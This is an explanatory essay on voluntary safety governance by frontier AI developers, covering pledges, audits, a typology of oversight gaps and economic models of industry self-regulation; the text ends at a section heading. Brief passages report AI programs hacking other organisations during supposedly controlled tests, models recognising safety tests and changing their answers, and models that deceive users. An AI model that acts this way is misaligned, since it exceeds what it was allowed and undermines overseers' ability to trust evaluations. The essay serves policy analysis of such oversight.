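# Which gaps in frontier AI oversight can developer self-governance fill?

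## What does self-governance by AI developers consist of?

Developer self-governance consists of the safety rules that artificial intelligence (AI) companies set, apply and check themselves, individually or jointly, without being legally required to. It mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, a web browser or permission to run code. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen organisations accepted, defines frontier AI to include models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI when a competitor releases a better one.

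Self-governance by AI developers consists of rules that a company writes for itself, rules that companies agree on among themselves, and public pledges that governments broker. California and the European Union have since turned parts of these voluntary commitments into law, and the laws rely on those commitments.

### One company's own rules

Self-governance starts with capability tests, which developers usually call evaluations. These are sets of tasks that show whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers may ask the model exam questions about handling viruses, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. They may also have specialists spend days trying to get harmful answers out of it, which is known as red-teaming. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have asked badly. METR's *Common Elements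 of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a nonprofit evaluator's comparison of developers' published policies, therefore lists as one common element an intention to test in a way that "does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". Another is a timetable for testing before deployment, during training and after release.

A safety framework ties the scores to decisions. It is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, which must be in place before the developer proceeds. METR also lists two kinds of stopping rule, which place quite different burdens on a company. A company that halts deployment keeps the model from its customers but may go on using it internally, while one that halts development stops making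 the model more capable.

For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, included a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Opus 4, and could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Under the policy, that doubt was enough to trigger a higher tier of safeguards, which Anthropic applied when it released the model. It added classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to block weapons content. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would have to copy to run it. The policy worked roughly as designed, but Anthropic itself had written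 the threshold, interpreted the results and decided which safeguards were sufficient.

Outsiders learn about such decisions mainly from the report that a developer publishes with a new model, often called a "system card" or "model card". A typical report describes the safety tests, the model's known limits and the results of red-teaming, but leaves out anything the developer considers too dangerous to publish. Companies differ widely in how well they keep these promises.

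Someone inside the company also has to check that staff follow the framework. In most large firms this is the job of internal audit, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes as a management function that gives independent assurance about governance, risk management and internal controls. The auditors are independent because they report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. They are supposed to have continuous access to everything, which few outsiders have. Listed companies, banks and public bodies normally have an internal audit function.

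### Rules agreed among companies

Developers do less to govern themselves jointly than individually. Their main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. It develops shared methods and gives its members a place to exchange information about risks.

A typical example of the Frontier Model Forum's work is its report on third-party assessments, which distinguishes several functions they can serve. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's existing work by repeating some tests, reviewing the method, or asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, they examine the same safety claim using their own methods. This distinction is useful to anyone who reads that outsiders have "assessed" a model, because a confirmatory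 review can catch an error in the developer's test but is unlikely to reveal a danger the developer never tested for. It does not commit companies to either kind of assessment, though, and each still decides which to commission.

### Pledges brokered by governments

Three pledges mark the main line of development in the third layer. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made eight voluntary commitments. Under the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies would:

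- red-team their models, internally and with outside experts, for biological, chemical, radiological, cyber and societal risks;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum they would set up or join;
- guard unreleased model weights against theft and against insiders;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
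- publish a report on each significant new model;
- put research on bias, discrimination and privacy first;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these hardly constrains an AI company. The others were real commitments, but a scope clause determined which models they covered. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every later flagship model, but if the frontier moves as new models are released, it covers only a model more powerful than all others. A second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This suited the signatories, most of which were some way behind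 the leading developers. In both texts, the companies stated that they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The next pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further and made safety frameworks a general expectation. Its sixteen signers included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, alongside the large American developers. According to the text that the UK and South Korean governments announced, each signer pledged to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the signer had arrived at them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the signer would not develop or deploy the model.

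That is the strongest promise in any of the three pledges, but the same text gives signers wide discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as their home governments. They consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate". They must tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They must also explain how outsiders take part in judging their risks, "if at all".

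President Trump and six executives signed the third pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is also called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is here just Trump's preferred term for AI in general. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their programs had hacked other firms and government agencies during what were supposed to be controlled tests, according to the AFP report in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). On 21 September, more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models.

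The signers were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. All of these companies except Nvidia had joined the Seoul commitments. Microsoft, which had also joined them and develops its own models, did not sign. The text is under 400 words and contains four commitments, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend. The controls will cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that any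 problems get fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangement and receive the reports.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, these four contain no capability threshold and no condition under which a company must stop. They go further than either predecessor on checking, because every signer has now promised an outside assessment rather than agreeing only to consider one where appropriate.

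Nobody is responsible for enforcing the accord. The document states no mechanism for holding a company liable for a breach, and its last paragraph suggests only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Asked about misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission. Musk said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but he also thought that firms could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing louder. Both points seem right. The prospect of stricter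 rules holds the companies to the accord, but that prospect can fade.

For two months the commitments had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the chairs of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some dates. Semafor first reported this in a story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the details that evening, listing SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI, which had been listed in September. The table matches the September commitments to the dates given in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

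| Commitment of September 2026 | Step agreed in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
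| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are for setting things up; as Stan observes, the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. The wording on board review is softer still. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, will now carry messages between the companies and the task force, replacing separate channels for each firm.

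Besides the American accord, another recent agreement is the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that it includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" and has no deadlines.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation, certification and audit

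In self-regulation, which other industries have used, an industry's own firms control its conduct, usually through a trade association's code. A single company's safety framework falls short of this because no other firm has a say in it. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer because it is an association, but its report on assessments gives guidance on method and does not set rules that members could break.

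In co-regulation, firms write or administer the rules and a public authority backs, checks or enforces them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example, since companies sign it voluntarily but use it to show that they meet duties in the AI Act.

The Joint Commitment is harder to classify, but self-regulation is the better label for now. It has some public backing, since a president signed it and officials negotiated its deadlines. But no agency is responsible for inspecting the controls, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Duball treats the accord as self-regulation, and so does Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, who sees it as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard. The label "self-regulation" would no longer fit if the task force or Congress gained the power to demand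 the auditors' reports.

Certification is a statement by an outside body that a firm or product meets a written standard. None of the three pledges provides for it, and it could not start yet because the signers have no common standard. An industry standards body that is still being planned might supply one.

That leaves the third-party audit, a check of a firm's conduct or claims by an organisation that is neither the firm nor its customer. The term covers checks of very different depth. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. The developer has usually made these claims already. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a much wider check of the whole organisation, including how it uses its models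 internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. It also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers what conclusions a given audit can support. The first level would be the baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The Joint Commitment would accept either sort. Its external "auditor or evaluator" has to establish whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) singles out this weakness, arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Each signer is due to hire its auditor by 31 December, a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor would need to find the company at fault.

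## What kinds of oversight gap are there, and how can they be told apart?

An auditor with full access to an AI company could tell outsiders whether its safety controls had worked as described. The auditor could not judge whether the controls were strict enough until somebody had settled on a standard. Even if the controls were plainly too weak, the auditor could not stop the company from releasing its model. Oversight can therefore lack information, a standard, or the power to enforce it, and a remedy for one of these gaps may not help with another.

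An information gap exists because the developer knows something relevant that outsiders cannot see or check. A contested-norm gap would remain even if everyone had the same facts, because people disagree about what is acceptable. A missing-institution gap would remain even with shared facts and an agreed rule, because no body has the power to act on them. Closing this last kind of gap may require a new regulator, or only a new legal power for an existing one.

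### A test in three steps

To tell the gaps apart, take a particular dispute about a developer's conduct and go through these steps in order:

1. Imagine that the developer disclosed everything it knew about the matter, in a form that outsiders could check. If that would settle the dispute, it is an information gap.
2. If people would go on disagreeing about what the developer should do, it is a contested-norm gap.
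3. If they would agree on the facts and the rule, but nobody could make the developer follow the rule, it is a missing-institution gap.

Suppose a company says that its new model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a critic doubts it. If the company has good test results that it kept private, there is an information gap, and the company can close it by sharing the results so that the critic can read them, repeat a few of the tests and withdraw the objection. In a second case, both sides already accept the same results, which show a small but real extra risk. The company thinks the model's value to medical research justifies the risk, and the critic does not. More testing will not settle the dispute, because they disagree about a norm. In a third case, both agree that the results should block the release under the company's own safety framework, but the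 company goes ahead anyway because a competitor is about to release a model. The gap here is the lack of a body with the power to stop the company.

### Where the categories come from

The idea of an information gap comes from economics. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) offered an explanation of why a car loses so much of its price once it leaves the showroom. The buyer of a new car does not know whether it is good or a "lemon". After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but the next buyer does not. Buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars therefore tend to keep them, and most of the used cars for sale are lemons.

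In a simple model, this stops all trade. Car quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2. The average car on offer is then worth 1.5 times p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is again less than the price.

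Akerlof then considered the case where owners and buyers have the same estimates of each car's quality. Trade resumes, even when those estimates are only probabilities. The market had failed because owners knew more than buyers, rather than because quality was uncertain.

A frontier AI developer is roughly in the position of the car's owner. It has tested the model and watched it work, while customers, governments and the public see mostly what it publishes. A careful developer may therefore struggle to prove that it is careful. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat standardised disclosure and independent audits as ways to reduce this information asymmetry. Akerlof also thought that private institutions might arise to deal with such problems, though he warned that they could become concentrations of power with "ill consequences of their own".

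The other two gaps have their closest ancestors in the study of international relations. Weiss and Thakur (2010), in *Global Governance and the UN*, examined how states and others manage common problems without a world government, and where they fall short. They identified five kinds of gap, which the United Nations Intellectual History Project's *The UN's Role in Global Governance* summarises:

- **Knowledge:** people lack a consensus on the nature, causes or size of a problem, as with global warming in the 1990s.
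- **Norms:** they lack a generally accepted standard of proper behaviour.
- **Policy:** they lack agreed principles and goals, or a programme of action to achieve them.
- **Institutions:** no body has the resources and autonomy to carry out a policy. There is, for instance, no overarching global institution to control nuclear weapons.
- **Compliance:** states fail to implement, monitor or enforce what they have agreed, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol's emission targets.

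The contested-norm gap is close to Weiss and Thakur's normative gap. The missing-institution gap combines their institutional gap with the enforcement side of their compliance gap, while the monitoring side is mostly a matter of information. Their policy gap has to be split between contested norms and missing institutions, because a dispute over goals is a contested norm, but an agreed goal that nobody has the authority to pursue needs an institution.

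Merging five categories into three loses some detail but keeps the distinction that matters most for self-governance. According to the United Nations Intellectual History Project, institutional gaps often exist "even when knowledge, norms, and policies are in evidence". The UN has also been better at supplying knowledge and norms than at making decisions "with teeth", so success with one gap does not guarantee success with the next. The test starts with information because, according to the same summary, people who cannot agree that a problem exists, or roughly how large it is, are badly placed to act on it.

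The nearest equivalent in AI policy divides a regulatory regime into safety standards, visibility for regulators and enforcement of compliance. *National Governance*, an introductory text, credits this division to Anderljung and colleagues (2023). The gaps are roughly what appears when one of the three parts is missing. The match is loosest for standards, because a government can have a written standard while its citizens still dispute how much risk it should allow.

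### When the developer does not know either

Weiss and Thakur's knowledge gap differs from Akerlof's problem in who lacks the information. In the early arguments over global warming, the main difficulty was that nobody had enough information, whereas Akerlof's car owner knows whether the car is good and the buyer doesn't. The same distinction applies to AI developers, who can disclose what they know but sometimes know no more than anyone else.

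*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements and considers whether disclosure could remove the obstacles in each. Disclosure could remove the obstacle to assessing COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its method is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if they had access. Disclosure helps less at the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff can review any one of them, but the number of devices strains their capacity.

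With frontier models the obstacle is often different. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI evaluators have no equivalent, because a test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Some models also recognise safety tests, with nearly 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and adjust their answers. Even with the model's weights and complete training records, an evaluator might be unable to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. Rost offers the overall pattern as a hypothesis, since it rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases. Whether or not those ratings are right, tests cannot prove that a capability is absent, so developers cannot supply that proof either.

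Shared ignorance of quality is fairly harmless in Akerlof's market, because buyers and sellers can bargain over averages and bear their own losses. Shared ignorance of an AI model's dangers can be more harmful, because the model may injure people who never bought or sold anything.

Shared ignorance is easy to mistake for a contested norm, because in both cases the dispute continues after disclosure. It helps to ask whether a good enough study, if one were possible, would settle the dispute. If it would, the gap is a lack of research. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The question of likelihood, at least, is largely factual, but perhaps no developer has the answer.

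Research can take years, but a company has to decide about a release now. Someone must therefore set a norm for how cautious to be when the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's policy, doubt alone was enough to trigger stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. A policy that required proof of danger could have allowed the same model to be released with weaker safeguards on the same evidence. Disclosure cannot remove the doubt, but it still helps by letting outsiders see how unsure the developer is.

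Rost also classes developers' voluntary commitments as a form of opacity, because the developers design the standards, run the tests and decide how to respond to the results. By the three-step test this is mainly a missing-institution gap, since more disclosure would help the public see these decisions but would not let any outsider change them. Rost's account of accountability, taken from Bovens, makes the same distinctions. It requires that outsiders can observe conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that this body can impose consequences.

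### Ten gaps in British oversight

A recent list from the British Parliament includes some harder cases for the test. On 13 October 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs who examine the work of the government department of that name, opened an inquiry into AI. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from government officials and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests frontier models.

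The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten "critical gaps" in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee points out that AISI "is not a regulator" and depends on developers' cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to new models before release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

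Many of the ten entries name a legal power or duty that Britain lacks. Taken literally, they would nearly all be missing-institution gaps, and the sorting would be useless. The table therefore applies the test to the problem behind each entry. The committee does not sort its list this way.

| Gap identified by the committee | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Contested norm | Perfect test results would show how likely a harm is. People would still disagree about how much risk to accept. |
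| II. Statutory powers for model access | Information and missing institution | Outsiders cannot examine a model unless the developer lets them in, and nobody can compel one that refuses. |
| III. Independent verification of safety claims | Information, with some shared ignorance | Outsiders could check many claims if they had the evidence, but no test can prove that a model lacks a capability. |
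| IV. Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | All three | Outsiders cannot see how a company uses an unreleased model, people can disagree about the proper limits, and no public body can enforce them. |
| V. Safety evidence before release | Information and contested norm | A developer can publish its evidence, but that does not settle how much evidence is enough. |
| VI. Mandatory incident reporting | Information | The developer often learns of an incident first. A prompt and complete report would give outsiders what they lack. |
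| VII. Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Missing institution | AISI and a company could agree that a model breaches an agreed limit, and AISI still could not order a halt. |
| VIII. Safeguards for irreversible release | Contested norm and missing institution | People with the same facts disagree about publishing model weights, and many of the companies that publish them are outside British jurisdiction. |
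| IX. Liability and redress | All three | Victims may not know that an AI system affected them, people disagree about who should pay, and the routes to a remedy are incomplete. |
| X. Protection for whistleblowers | Information and missing institution | Employees know things that outsiders do not. A company can promise not to punish them, but they need legal protection in case it breaks the promise. |

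Six of the ten gaps are mixed, and two of those, including internal deployment, involve all three kinds. A company can use a model in its own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds three weaknesses that recur across regulations and jurisdictions: ambiguous scope, fixed compliance criteria, and unequal information. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, because test methods and records of internal use can contain trade secrets. An internal model may also be more capable than anything the public can buy, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. If companies disclosed every internal use, regulators would know far more, but they would still need to decide which uses their rules cover and have the authority to stop the ones they forbid.

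Liability is mixed for other reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that no single body coordinates AI regulation in the UK. It argues that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. That principle is reasonable, but it is a norm rather than a finding, so a developer could accept every finding in the report and still argue that a careless deployer should pay. People are also often unaware that an AI system has affected their rights. An employer or a public authority may hold the missing information, so disclosure by the developer would not be enough.

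Applying the test to each part of a mixed gap separately makes the gap easier to handle. For example, the "evaluation gap" in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities, includes both a lack of technical tests and a lack of agreement on which capabilities endanger the public. A government could pay for excellent tests without resolving that disagreement. The other gaps the paper names are simpler to classify. People who discover a dangerous capability have reasons not to tell the government, which leaves an information gap. No one is clearly responsible for certain emerging risks, such as models that deceive their users, which is a missing-institution gap even if everyone knows about the risks.

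### Do the categories blur?

A company has to decide what counts as an incident before it can report one, even though incident reporting looks like the plainest information gap on the committee's list. This points to a general objection, that nobody can complete the first step of the test without already having answered the second. No developer can disclose everything, so somebody must choose what is relevant, and the choice depends on which harms people care about. A company might publish every result of its tests for biological weapons but nothing about racial discrimination, which it never measured. Someone concerned only with weapons would find no information gap, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is concerned with equality, would find a large one.

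Facts also influence norms. Thakur and Weiss (2009), in *United Nations "Policy"*, describe how new norms incorporate new knowledge, as when a norm of safe sex followed the discovery of how HIV spreads. But the United Nations Intellectual History Project observes that when people have taken ideological positions long before the evidence arrives, new data may not change their minds. Disclosure can therefore shrink a dispute about norms or leave it untouched, and it is hard to predict which.

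A norm can also be mistaken for a technical fact. Rost describes this happening under the European Union's AI Act, where standards bodies translate terms such as "fairness" and "human oversight" into technical specifications, and engineering judgement replaces the political debate behind the law. A company that meets the standard can then publish a score that readers may mistake for a neutral measurement, even though a committee chose which kind of fairness to measure.

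The objection shows that the boundaries are less clean than the three definitions suggest. But the test can still work if "everything relevant" means everything that any party to the dispute considers relevant, whether or not the others agree, because then nobody has to settle the norms before asking for the facts. A critic who cares about discrimination gets the figures on discrimination, or learns that the developer has none, and a critic who cares about weapons gets the results of the weapons tests. If they still disagree about the release, they disagree about a norm. In practice, one can ask each side what finding would change its mind. A side that can name one is waiting for information or research, while a side that cannot is probably defending a norm, even if it says it needs more data.

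Disclosure needs limits, since publishing everything would expose trade secrets and perhaps instructions for making weapons. Setting those limits is a choice about norms, and the Seoul commitments, with their exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy, leave much of that choice to developers. A developer that volunteers to fill an information gap therefore also partly decides how large the gap is. For example, it could report every incident that meets its own definition of "incident", and a government with a broader definition would still not know what the developer had left out.

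## Why would competing firms police themselves?

Safety rules cost money, and a company that adopts them voluntarily may lose business to a rival that does not. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that altruism can sustain self-regulation for long. Shareholders tend to remove managers who give away profits, and cheaper competitors tend to drive out the firms that keep such managers. Self-regulation therefore lasts mainly where it is profitable. It can be profitable by protecting an industry's reputation or preventing stricter laws, but every firm in the industry then benefits, including those that did nothing. Most of the theory comes from research on pollution, though little of it depends on what the firms make.

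### A reputation that firms share

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so a disaster at one company lowers their opinion of the others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare this shared reputation to a common pasture, which any one farmer can ruin for the rest. They cite research in which a drug recall by one company was followed by a 1% fall in the combined share value of 50 rivals. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American industry's safety institute concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

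AI developers seem to share a reputation too. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord after the hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although they may have had other reasons to sign.

Firms share a reputation largely because outsiders can't judge each one accurately. If outsiders could, they could reward and punish firms individually, and every firm would have its own reason to be careful. Lenox explains that a careful firm struggles to close this information gap alone, because its figures mean little without comparable figures from competitors, and publishing them may attract criticism from campaigners.

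### Free riding

Suppose an industry has five firms, and each can buy safeguards for 10. Each set of safeguards cuts the industry's reputational loss by 30, and the firms share that benefit equally, so each gains 6. A firm that buys safeguards spends 10 to gain 6, a net loss of 4 whatever the others do, so no firm buys them.

If all five firms bought, each would gain 30 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 20. But a firm that refused while the other four bought would gain 24 and pay nothing. Benefiting from others' good conduct without paying for it is called free riding.

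In an industry of two firms, the same safeguards would be worth 15 to the firm that buys them. They cost 10, so both firms buy. With *n* firms, the safeguards are worth 30/*n* to each buyer, which is more than 10 only if there are fewer than three firms.

An industry can do somewhat better at policing itself when its firms are unequal. In the five-firm example, suppose one firm is so prominent that it bears 40% of any damage to the industry's reputation, while the others bear 15% each. The prominent firm gains 12 from its own safeguards, which cost 10, so it buys them and profits by 2. Each of the others gains 4.5 without spending anything. Self-regulation can therefore begin with the most prominent firms, even though their smaller rivals profit more from it. Lenox reports that large companies did lead the chemical industry's programme.

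### Adding the threat of a law

Now suppose lawmakers are considering a law that would cost each of the five equal firms 40. The law has a 0.6 probability of passing, which falls to 0.3 only if all five firms buy safeguards. If they all do, the law's expected cost to each firm falls from 24 to 12. The table shows one firm's total result, counting safeguards, reputation and the expected cost of the law.

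| Other firms that buy safeguards | Result if this firm buys | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28 | −24 |
| 1 | −22 | −18 |
| 2 | −16 | −12 |
| 3 | −10 | −6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |

There are now two stable outcomes. If no firm buys safeguards, none gains by being the first. If every firm buys them, a firm that stopped would save 10 but lose 6 in reputation and 12 in expected legal costs. Each firm is 32 better off when all buy safeguards than when none do, but the industry can stay in the worse outcome because no single firm can shift it to the better one.

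Whether the firms all buy safeguards depends on how much they trust one another. A firm that buys them gains 8 if the other four do too and loses 4 if any of them doesn't, so it should buy only if it thinks the chance that all four will is greater than one in three. If it thinks they decide independently, it has to be about 76% sure of each one. An outside audit could therefore help, even if it punished nobody, by giving each firm more reason to trust its rivals.

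Good conduct must also be able to reduce the threat of a law. Without the law, a firm's safeguards cost it 4 more than they bring in. Since the law would cost it 40, complying is worthwhile only if it lowers the law's probability by more than 0.1. That is impossible if the law had almost no chance of passing anyway, or if lawmakers will pass it whatever the firms do. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* similarly concludes that a single polluter and its regulator can always find an agreement that suits both, but that the amount of clean-up depends on how likely legislation is.

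Lawmakers may care more about an industry's total performance than about each firm's. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and threatens to tax both firms if they miss the target. If both cooperate, each cuts 2 units and earns a profit of 96. If only one cooperates, it cuts all 4 units and earns 84, while the other earns 100. If neither cooperates, both are taxed and each earns 64.

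In the stable outcome, one firm cuts all the pollution and the other free rides. The firm making the cuts resents this but still prefers a profit of 84 to one of 64. The public gets cleaner air, but the cuts cost more than necessary because each further unit is more expensive to remove than the last. The two firms' combined profit before tax is 184, against 192 if they had split the work. When Dawson and Segerson tighten the target to 12 units, a third stable outcome appears in which neither firm cooperates and the government imposes the tax.

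Free riding does less damage when good conduct by some firms can make up for neglect by others. With pollution, for example, a tonne removed at one factory often offsets a tonne released at another. Safeguards at one AI developer may not make up for neglect at another, because even excellent safeguards do not stop a criminal from using a competitor's dangerous model.

### Harm that never reaches the firms

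The five-firm example has so far counted only the firms' own gains and losses. Suppose each firm could also buy a stronger safeguard for a further 20. This would reduce the industry's reputational loss by only 10 more, but would also prevent harm worth 40 to people who never become customers, sue or learn who hurt them.

The stronger safeguard costs 20 and brings society benefits of 50, but it saves the industry only 10. The industry would therefore refuse it even if all five firms merged into one and free riding disappeared, unless lawmakers made it clear that the basic safeguards were not enough. Successful self-regulation leads firms to do what is best for the industry as a whole, which may be much less than the public wants.

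Developers have less commercial reason to prevent a harm when victims cannot trace it to its source, when it comes years later, or when it is so large that the responsible company would go bankrupt before paying for it. Commercial incentives also fall short on contested norms, such as the threshold for dangerous capabilities. Developers might all agree on a threshold and respect it, but they would have no commercial reason to set it where the people exposed to the risk would.

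### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Firms may voluntarily improve their conduct to keep a law off the agenda. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, firms first choose how much to improve. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes effort because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they do campaign, the two sides compete for influence over how strict the law will be. The firms foresee this and look for the smallest improvement that would make a campaign not worth the effort.

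Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. If the firms do nothing, citizens campaign and end up with 70. If the firms volunteer improvements worth 71, a law would add only 29, which is less than the cost of a campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 71 instead of 70, the firms avoid the last improvements, which are often the most expensive, and neither side spends anything on lobbying. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which everyone gains like this. They also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which fits the idea that firms respond to the threat of a campaign.

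Whether the public gains depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the government would have passed the law without a campaign, the public would have had the full 100, so the firms' offer leaves it 29 worse off. The firms can also offer less when a campaign is more expensive. If it costs 80, they need to offer only 21, and if it costs more than 100, they can offer nothing.

People may also misjudge how much the firms' safeguards are worth to them. If they believe the safeguards are worth 71 when the true value is 20, they give up a campaign that would have left them with 70. This danger is serious for frontier AI, where even experts struggle to tell how well a safeguard works. Foreigners and future generations cannot campaign, so they have no influence over how much the firms offer. At some point, offering safeguards to head off a campaign becomes capture, in which an industry steers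 rules toward its own interest.

Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, accept that some voluntary programmes exist to prevent legislation, but point out that this cannot explain why environmental groups, which often criticise business, set up their own. They also care more about effects than motives, since a programme that began as a way to avoid regulation may become serious later. That is possible, but firms in the Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model have no reason to do more than the threat of regulation requires.

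### Joining without complying

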